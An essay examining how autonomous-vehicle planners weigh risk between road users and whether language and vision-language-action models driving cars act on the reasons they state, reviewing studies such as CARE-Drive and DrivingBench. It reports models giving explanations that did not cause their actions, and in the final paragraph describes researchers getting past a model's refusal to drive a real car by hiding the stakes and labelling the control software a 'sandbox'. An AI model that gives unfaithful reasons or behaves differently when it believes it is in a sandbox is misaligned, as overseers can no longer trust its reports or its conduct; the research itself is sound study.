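Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted in October 2023, defends the selection at length, though not as a direct reply. He looked at how philosophers and others distribute things such as money and donor organs, and kept principles that fit the German and European guidelines and could be written as formulas. He rejected egoism and altruism because both depend on knowing which person is in the AV. He also rejected choosing at random because not taking the trajectory that looked best would be hard to justify. He argues that several principles are necessary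 because each produces strange results on its own.

The survey gives the combination some empirical support. For 81% of participants, some set of weights matched all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. This shows that the formula can describe many people's choices between simple options, but not that those choices were right or that the formula leads to good decisions in traffic. Geisslinger concedes that his method cannot guarantee a complete list of principles.

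In their 2025 book, Paulo and Kirchmair look for "sensible ways of accounting for both public morality and traditional moral theory". Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, largely accepts their analysis but finds that they only hint at how software could follow their recommendations. Their justification is more careful than the debatable one behind the Munich planner's precise formulas, but engineers would struggle to turn it into code.

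### Measuring the risk from any planner

A benchmark could use the risk estimates without adopting the Munich weights. It would record the trajectory an AV chose, then use a common set of models to calculate each road user's risk on that trajectory and on several alternatives the AV could have taken. Tolksdorf and colleagues already do something similar, recording the risk to the AV and to the other road users regardless of whose risk the planner is minimising.

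B is worse than C for everyone, so such a test could fail an AV that chose B over C without anyone having to decide between the ethical principles. A choice between A and C involves a real conflict of interests, so the test would record who bore the risk and leave the judgement to whoever sets the standard. Combined results from many scenarios would also show whether an AV put one group, such as cyclists, at greater risk than human drivers do.

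Geisslinger suggests building a library of scenarios in which the principles disagree. In most of the 2,000 scenarios, the ethical and selfish planners' trajectories looked almost the same, and the differences became clear only in the totals. But in some scenarios, the trajectories favoured by two principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. Those scenarios would make efficient tests, although Geisslinger does not settle what result should count as a pass.

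The test's models should be independent of the planner's. The Munich planner had an advantage in its own evaluation because the researchers measured risk with the same model that the planner used to minimise it. The test should also use road users' true positions, because an AV's software calculates no risk for a cyclist it fails to detect.

### How reliable are very small probabilities?

Most risks in traffic are close to zero, and small errors in a prediction can change them enormously. Suppose an AV passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, and a collision happens if the cyclist drifts at least that far towards it. With a normal distribution, the probability depends on the standard deviation, which measures how far the cyclist typically strays from the predicted path:

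| Standard deviation | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.4 m | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.5 m | 1 in 740 |

Adding ten centimetres of uncertainty makes the collision about 300 times as likely. The normal distribution may also be the wrong shape. Geisslinger notes that it extends beyond the edges of the road, so the model assigns some probability to places a vehicle could not reach and underestimates the probability of a collision in the places where a vehicle could be.

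Researchers cannot determine such numbers by direct observation. Even after 30 million similar passes without a collision, they could be only 95% confident that the probability of a collision was below one in 10 million. Measuring how often cyclists drift by half a metre or a metre is more practical, but researchers would still have to extrapolate from those cases to the rare ones.

A risk limit also depends on the period it covers. In the Munich planner, the limit of one in 10 million applies to a trajectory of two seconds. An AV that always drove at exactly that limit would seriously injure someone about once every 5,600 hours. A fleet of 10,000 such vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would do so about 18 times a day.

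Comparisons of risk between trajectories are more reliable than absolute risk estimates, because an error in the model often affects both trajectories in the same direction. Researchers could repeat a benchmark's calculations with several values for the standard deviation and draw conclusions only where the ranking stayed the same. If C had a lower risk than B for everyone each time, they could rank C as safer without knowing the exact probabilities.

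### Conflicts without much risk

Many everyday conflicts involve hardly any risk of injury. On the no-passing road, the risk may be close to zero whether the AV follows the cyclist at a safe distance or overtakes widely with a clear view. The measure would correctly rule out squeezing past within the lane, but it would not count the passenger's delay, the queue behind, the cyclist's unease or the crossing of the solid line, which are the main considerations in choosing between the other two manoeuvres.

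The Munich planner's cost function includes travel time and comfort, but only for the AV. A driver who has to brake gently to let the AV merge loses time but is in little danger, so the function doesn't count that loss.

Risk estimates may partly reflect fear. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite studies in which similar estimates correlated with how risky a situation felt to people. But a pedestrian who has to press herself against a van can be frightened even if the AV was certain to miss her, and the estimate does not include the three seconds she loses. At an empty junction, the estimated risk to others is zero whether the AV stops or rolls through, so the measure cannot show whether the AV should obey the stop sign.

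## Can a test show that a model responds to the right reasons?

An AV gets the same trajectory score whether it stays behind the cyclist for the cyclist's sake or only because of the solid lines. Vision-language models seem to offer a way to identify the reason, because they can recommend a manoeuvre and explain it in ordinary sentences.

The explanation may have had nothing to do with the choice. Earlier research found that language models sometimes justify an answer with reasons that did not produce it. Someone who reads that the car waited "to protect the cyclist" might expect it to protect cyclists on every road, when it waited only because of the solid lines.

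In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues therefore apply the tracking condition to the recommendations themselves. They first choose a model and a prompt, then keep both fixed and vary the traffic.

### Choosing a model and a prompt

In every prompt, the model has the role of making decisions for an AV and must choose between overtaking a cyclist and staying behind. A still image from the CARLA simulator shows the driver's view. The text adds facts such as the cyclist's speed, the 10-metre gap and how long the AV has been following the cyclist. In the first stage that time is 24 seconds, which the researchers assume is long enough to make the cyclist uncomfortable and the driver impatient.

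Some prompts also contain the thirteen categories of reasons from the expert interviews, written as a policy. Under this policy, avoiding physical harm always comes first, and the model must weigh the other reasons, such as legality and comfort, against each other. A prompt may also instruct the model to reason step by step ("chain-of-thought") or to work through the benefits and risks of both options before it chooses ("tree-of-thought").

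The researchers ran each combination 30 times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. They counted overtaking as correct because most of the experts who had volunteered a preference favored it. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake on an empty road.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Task and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
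| Task, reasons and chain-of-thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Task, reasons and tree-of-thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

No model overtook when the prompt left out the reasons, even if the prompt told it how to think. GPT-4.1 overtook in two thirds of the runs when it was given the reasons, and in every run when it was also told how to think. The smallest model overtook only when the prompt included both, and even then it mostly stayed behind.

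Suryana and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 and tried both thinking methods in three traffic situations, with and without an instruction to explain the decision in a few sentences. These are the overtaking rates:

| Situation | Chain, no limit | Chain, few sentences | Tree, no limit | Tree, few sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50% | 97% | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car | 30% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
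| Car behind, no oncoming car | 17% | 10% | 40% | 3% |

The length of a model's explanation should not affect whether it is safe or fair to overtake. Yet with an oncoming car and the tree-of-thought prompt, GPT-4.1 overtook in 93% of runs with no length limit and in none when it had to be brief.

The researchers chose tree-of-thought for the second stage partly because they interpreted the 93% as strong agreement with the experts. But the experts' answer was about a road with an empty opposite lane. Someone who would cross the solid lines there might well wait for an oncoming car to pass, so the 93% could equally be evidence against the prompt.

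### Changing the traffic

In the second stage, an oncoming car was always present. Suryana and colleagues varied five things: the time-to-collision (TTC) with that car once the AV was in its lane, whether another car was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the AV had followed the cyclist, and the limit on the explanation. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times.

They then fitted a formula that estimates the probability of overtaking from the five factors. The table gives its estimates for the shortest and longest TTC in the test. In the first row, there is no car behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following and no limit on the explanation. Each later row changes one of these conditions.

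| Change | Oncoming car at 1.7 s | Oncoming car at 8.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 74% |
| Car behind | 35% | 92% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 6% | 55% |
| 24 seconds of following | 12% | 73% |
| Explanation in a few sentences | 0.2% | 4% |

The response to TTC is in the right direction, since overtaking is safer when the oncoming car is further away. But the formula overstates how often GPT-4.1 overtakes when TTC is short. The table gives 35% at 1.7 seconds because the formula fits one smooth curve to all the data, while GPT-4.1 hardly ever overtook at that TTC.

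GPT-4.1 was less likely to overtake when the passenger was in a hurry, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It may have treated the mention of hurry as a warning against rash driving, but the experiment can't confirm this. Whether this response is a fault also depends on the standard used to judge it. Under the European recommendations, hurry would not justify crossing the lines, but it would hardly be a reason against overtaking either.

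The effect of a car behind is more puzzling. Suryana and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 overtook more often with a car behind because of social pressure from its driver, as happens with people. In the first stage, however, which had no oncoming car, adding a car behind cut overtaking from 77% to 40%, or from 97% to 3% with short explanations. Social pressure does not explain these decreases.

Following time had no clear effect on average. This is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 ignores the cyclist's discomfort, because the test used times of 12, 18 and 24 seconds. The researchers assume that discomfort starts at 10 seconds, so the cyclist would already have been uncomfortable in every run.

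Limiting the length of the explanation had the largest effect. Overtaking fell by more under this limit than it rose when the oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7. If a manufacturer shortened the explanations to save time, the car might drive quite differently even though nobody had changed its policy.

### Agreement, obedience and old models

The researchers selected the prompt because it agreed with the experts, so its later agreement is not independent evidence. Finding out how well the prompt performs requires a separate test on new scenarios, but the second stage reused some from the first, such as an oncoming car at 8.5 seconds. A stronger design would select the prompt using some conflicts, such as the cyclist and the fallen branch, and test it on others, such as merging.

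Putting the reasons in the prompt creates a different problem, because the wording itself may affect the model's choice. GPT-4.1 may have overtaken because it responded to the cyclist's and the passenger's interests, or because it treated a policy that lists comfort and efficiency beside legality as permission to break the rule. In all 360 explanations from the three traffic situations, it acknowledged that crossing the lines was illegal, so ignorance of the law does not explain the overtaking.

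It would help to test GPT-4.1 with a second policy that put legality above comfort. If it then always stayed behind the bicycle, it would be following whichever policy it was given. A regulator might want that, since legislators' reasons can also satisfy the tracking condition. But following a list of reasons doesn't show that a model would respond to a reason missing from the list, such as a child wobbling on the back of the bicycle.

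*CARE-Drive* says in its abstract that the reasons causally influence decisions, but in its discussion that the framework makes no causal claims. The abstract seems right about the reasons given in the prompt, because the researchers added that text themselves, kept the rest the same and saw the decisions change. They did not test whether GPT-4.1's written explanations influenced its decisions.

Collision counts cannot show whether a model responds to the right reasons. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a language model ten principles from Confucian texts, including benevolence and propriety, along with 135 worked driving examples. The model completed 93% of simulated motorway runs without a crash in the lightest of three traffic settings. That success rate does not show whether the principle of benevolence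 led the car to leave more room for other road users.

The three GPT-4.1 models are also well behind the models of late 2026. GPT-5.2 was already available, but Suryana and colleagues left it out because of access and cost. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on a newer model, so the percentages are best read as an illustration of the method. A rerun would be fairly easy because the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

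### Does the written reason steer the car?

Later studies test the explanations given by vision-language-action models, which write a reason and then produce a trajectory. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some of these models generate both the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, and the trajectory does not depend on the text. The stated reason can then match the trajectory without having caused it.

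In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of the reasoning that four such models had written. For instance, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the path was clear. The model then produced a new trajectory from the edited text and the original images. To account for the effect of wording alone, they subtracted the change in trajectory caused by a paraphrase that kept the original meaning.

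Changing the meaning of the text affected Alpamayo-1.5 most, but even there it moved the trajectory at most 19% as far as blanking out the cameras did. Blanking out the cameras is a drastic change, though, and the 19% is an average shift of about 0.6 metres, which could matter a great deal to a cyclist if it were sideways. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with dots had about five times the effect of changing its meaning.

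Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited statements with the trajectories that followed. AutoVLA's trajectory went to the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly below chance. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that explanations often describe movement relative to the scene, whereas a trajectory is a list of coordinates. For example, a car that moves slightly right on a left-hand bend may still end up to the left of its initial heading.

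AutoVLA's good record doesn't show that its text steers the car, and the clearest demonstration of why comes from ORION. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that ORION's stated actions matched its driving between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation. They then took an explanation that had accompanied braking and inserted it at other moments of a simulated drive:

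| Text inserted into ORION | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Original explanation | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| Same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION slowed down as much for scrambled words as for a coherent explanation, and more for a single meaningless word. Anyone who had only compared its statements with its driving would have concluded that its driving depended on the meaning of its explanations.

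Alpamayo-1.5's driving matched its statements less often, but the model did respond to their meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text describing a car ahead while the road was empty, it drove 20 metres less in about six seconds. They warn that the simulator's images differ from the real footage the model was trained on, which probably made it rely on text more than it normally would.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *CausalDriveBench*. When they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory text, its trajectory did not change, but they tried this on only one scene. The results most likely differ because the text matters more when the images are unfamiliar or leave several options open. If so, a model's explanations need testing in the situations where people will rely on them, including conflicts in which both options look safe.

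Training can strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its actions. Alpamayo-1.5's developers trained it to match its actions to its text, and inserted text affected it three to five times as much as it affected the earlier Alpamayo-R1. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a training reward with a separate term for faithful reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) found that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning in language models generally, so training on accuracy alone does not guarantee it.

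### Reasons that the model has to see

*CARE-Drive* gives the model most of the relevant facts in text. GPT-4.1 received the time to collision (TTC) as a number, and only the text included the car behind. The images stayed the same while the TTC changed from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, so they can't have matched it every time. On the road, an AV's sensors could supply some of these numbers, but the AV wouldn't receive a sentence saying that the cyclist was uneasy.

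Tests of moral judgement suggest that this difference matters. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same dilemmas as text, as captions the models had written from images, and as the images themselves. Each image contained the written description as well as the scene, and the researchers checked that the models could read it.

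When the dilemmas were presented as text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time if acting would save one life and lose ten, and about 60% of the time if it would save ten and lose one. With images, the rate stayed between 30% and 35% regardless of how many lives would be saved or lost. Captions had little effect on most models, so extra detail alone did not cause the difference. An AV with the same weakness might respond to the number of pedestrians when a prompt states it but not when they are on the road ahead.

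These were sacrificial dilemmas drawn in the style of a computer game, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a model would behave when following a cyclist. Gemini-2.5-flash and the larger of two Qwen models were more consistent than most, which gives some reason to expect better from the models of late 2026. Irrelevant changes can also sway such models. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 vision-language models and found that pressure from a user, misleading text and similar manipulations reversed 40% of moral judgements on average.

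A test of reasons therefore has to include changes that should make no difference. To do this, Chembu and colleagues sort what a camera sees into three groups in their questions. A green light is "active" because the car is moving because of it. A pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk is "dormant" but would matter if they stepped onto it, and a parked van off to the side is a "distractor". The best of 13 models answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for guessing.

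Manalu and colleagues changed the images directly, by erasing an object that the model had given as its reason. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the trajectory did not always match the new explanation. The same kind of editing would suit the no-passing road:

| Change to the images | What a model that tracks the reason should do |
|---|---|
| Solid lines become dashed | Overtake more readily |
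| Cyclist keeps looking back at the car | Drop back, or overtake with more room |
| Oncoming car is closer | Overtake less readily |
| Cyclist's jacket is a different colour, equally visible | Drive as before |

The first change would show whether an AV waits because of the lines or for another reason. *CARE-Drive* could not show this because the lines were solid in every run. Such variants seem feasible, since *DriveCombo* (2026) already turns written traffic rules into simulated scenes, including some in which rules conflict.

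### From a still image to a moving car

Suryana and colleagues also connected GPT-4.1 to a simulated car, which overtook the cyclist on an empty road and stayed behind when a car was coming. To get answers in time, they used short explanations, which took about 4 to 6 seconds. But with short explanations, GPT-4.1 had almost stopped responding to the other factors. The version that did respond to them needed nearly 20 seconds to decide, by which time an oncoming car would probably have passed.

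*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four newer general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla along a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a safety driver's foot over the brake. The car could keep moving while a model generated its next command, and each command came with a written reason.

| Model | Best result in up to three attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Finished, on the second attempt |
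| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% of the course |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |

Astra took almost five minutes to reach the finish, and a person would need less than one minute. Each model had only one series of attempts, so the ranking is uncertain.

The models' written reasons were often right but did not change how they drove. After its second failure, Grok wrote that it would send each new command before the previous one ran out, but on the third attempt every command came too late. Sol correctly wrote that the colour of the cones was irrelevant, then drove straight ahead and failed at the same place. A test that graded only the explanations would miss this fault, which is different from inventing a reason afterwards.

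The course had no other road users, so there was no conflict of interests. Adding one might be difficult. During development, Astra often refused to drive, especially when the software identified the car as a real vehicle. Assurances about the safety driver only made it refuse sooner. Ramabadran and colleagues solved the problem by telling the models less about the physical stakes and putting the word "sandbox" in the name of the control software. A test of conflicting interests could not use the same solution, because the danger to a real cyclist is one of the reasons the model is supposed to respond to.
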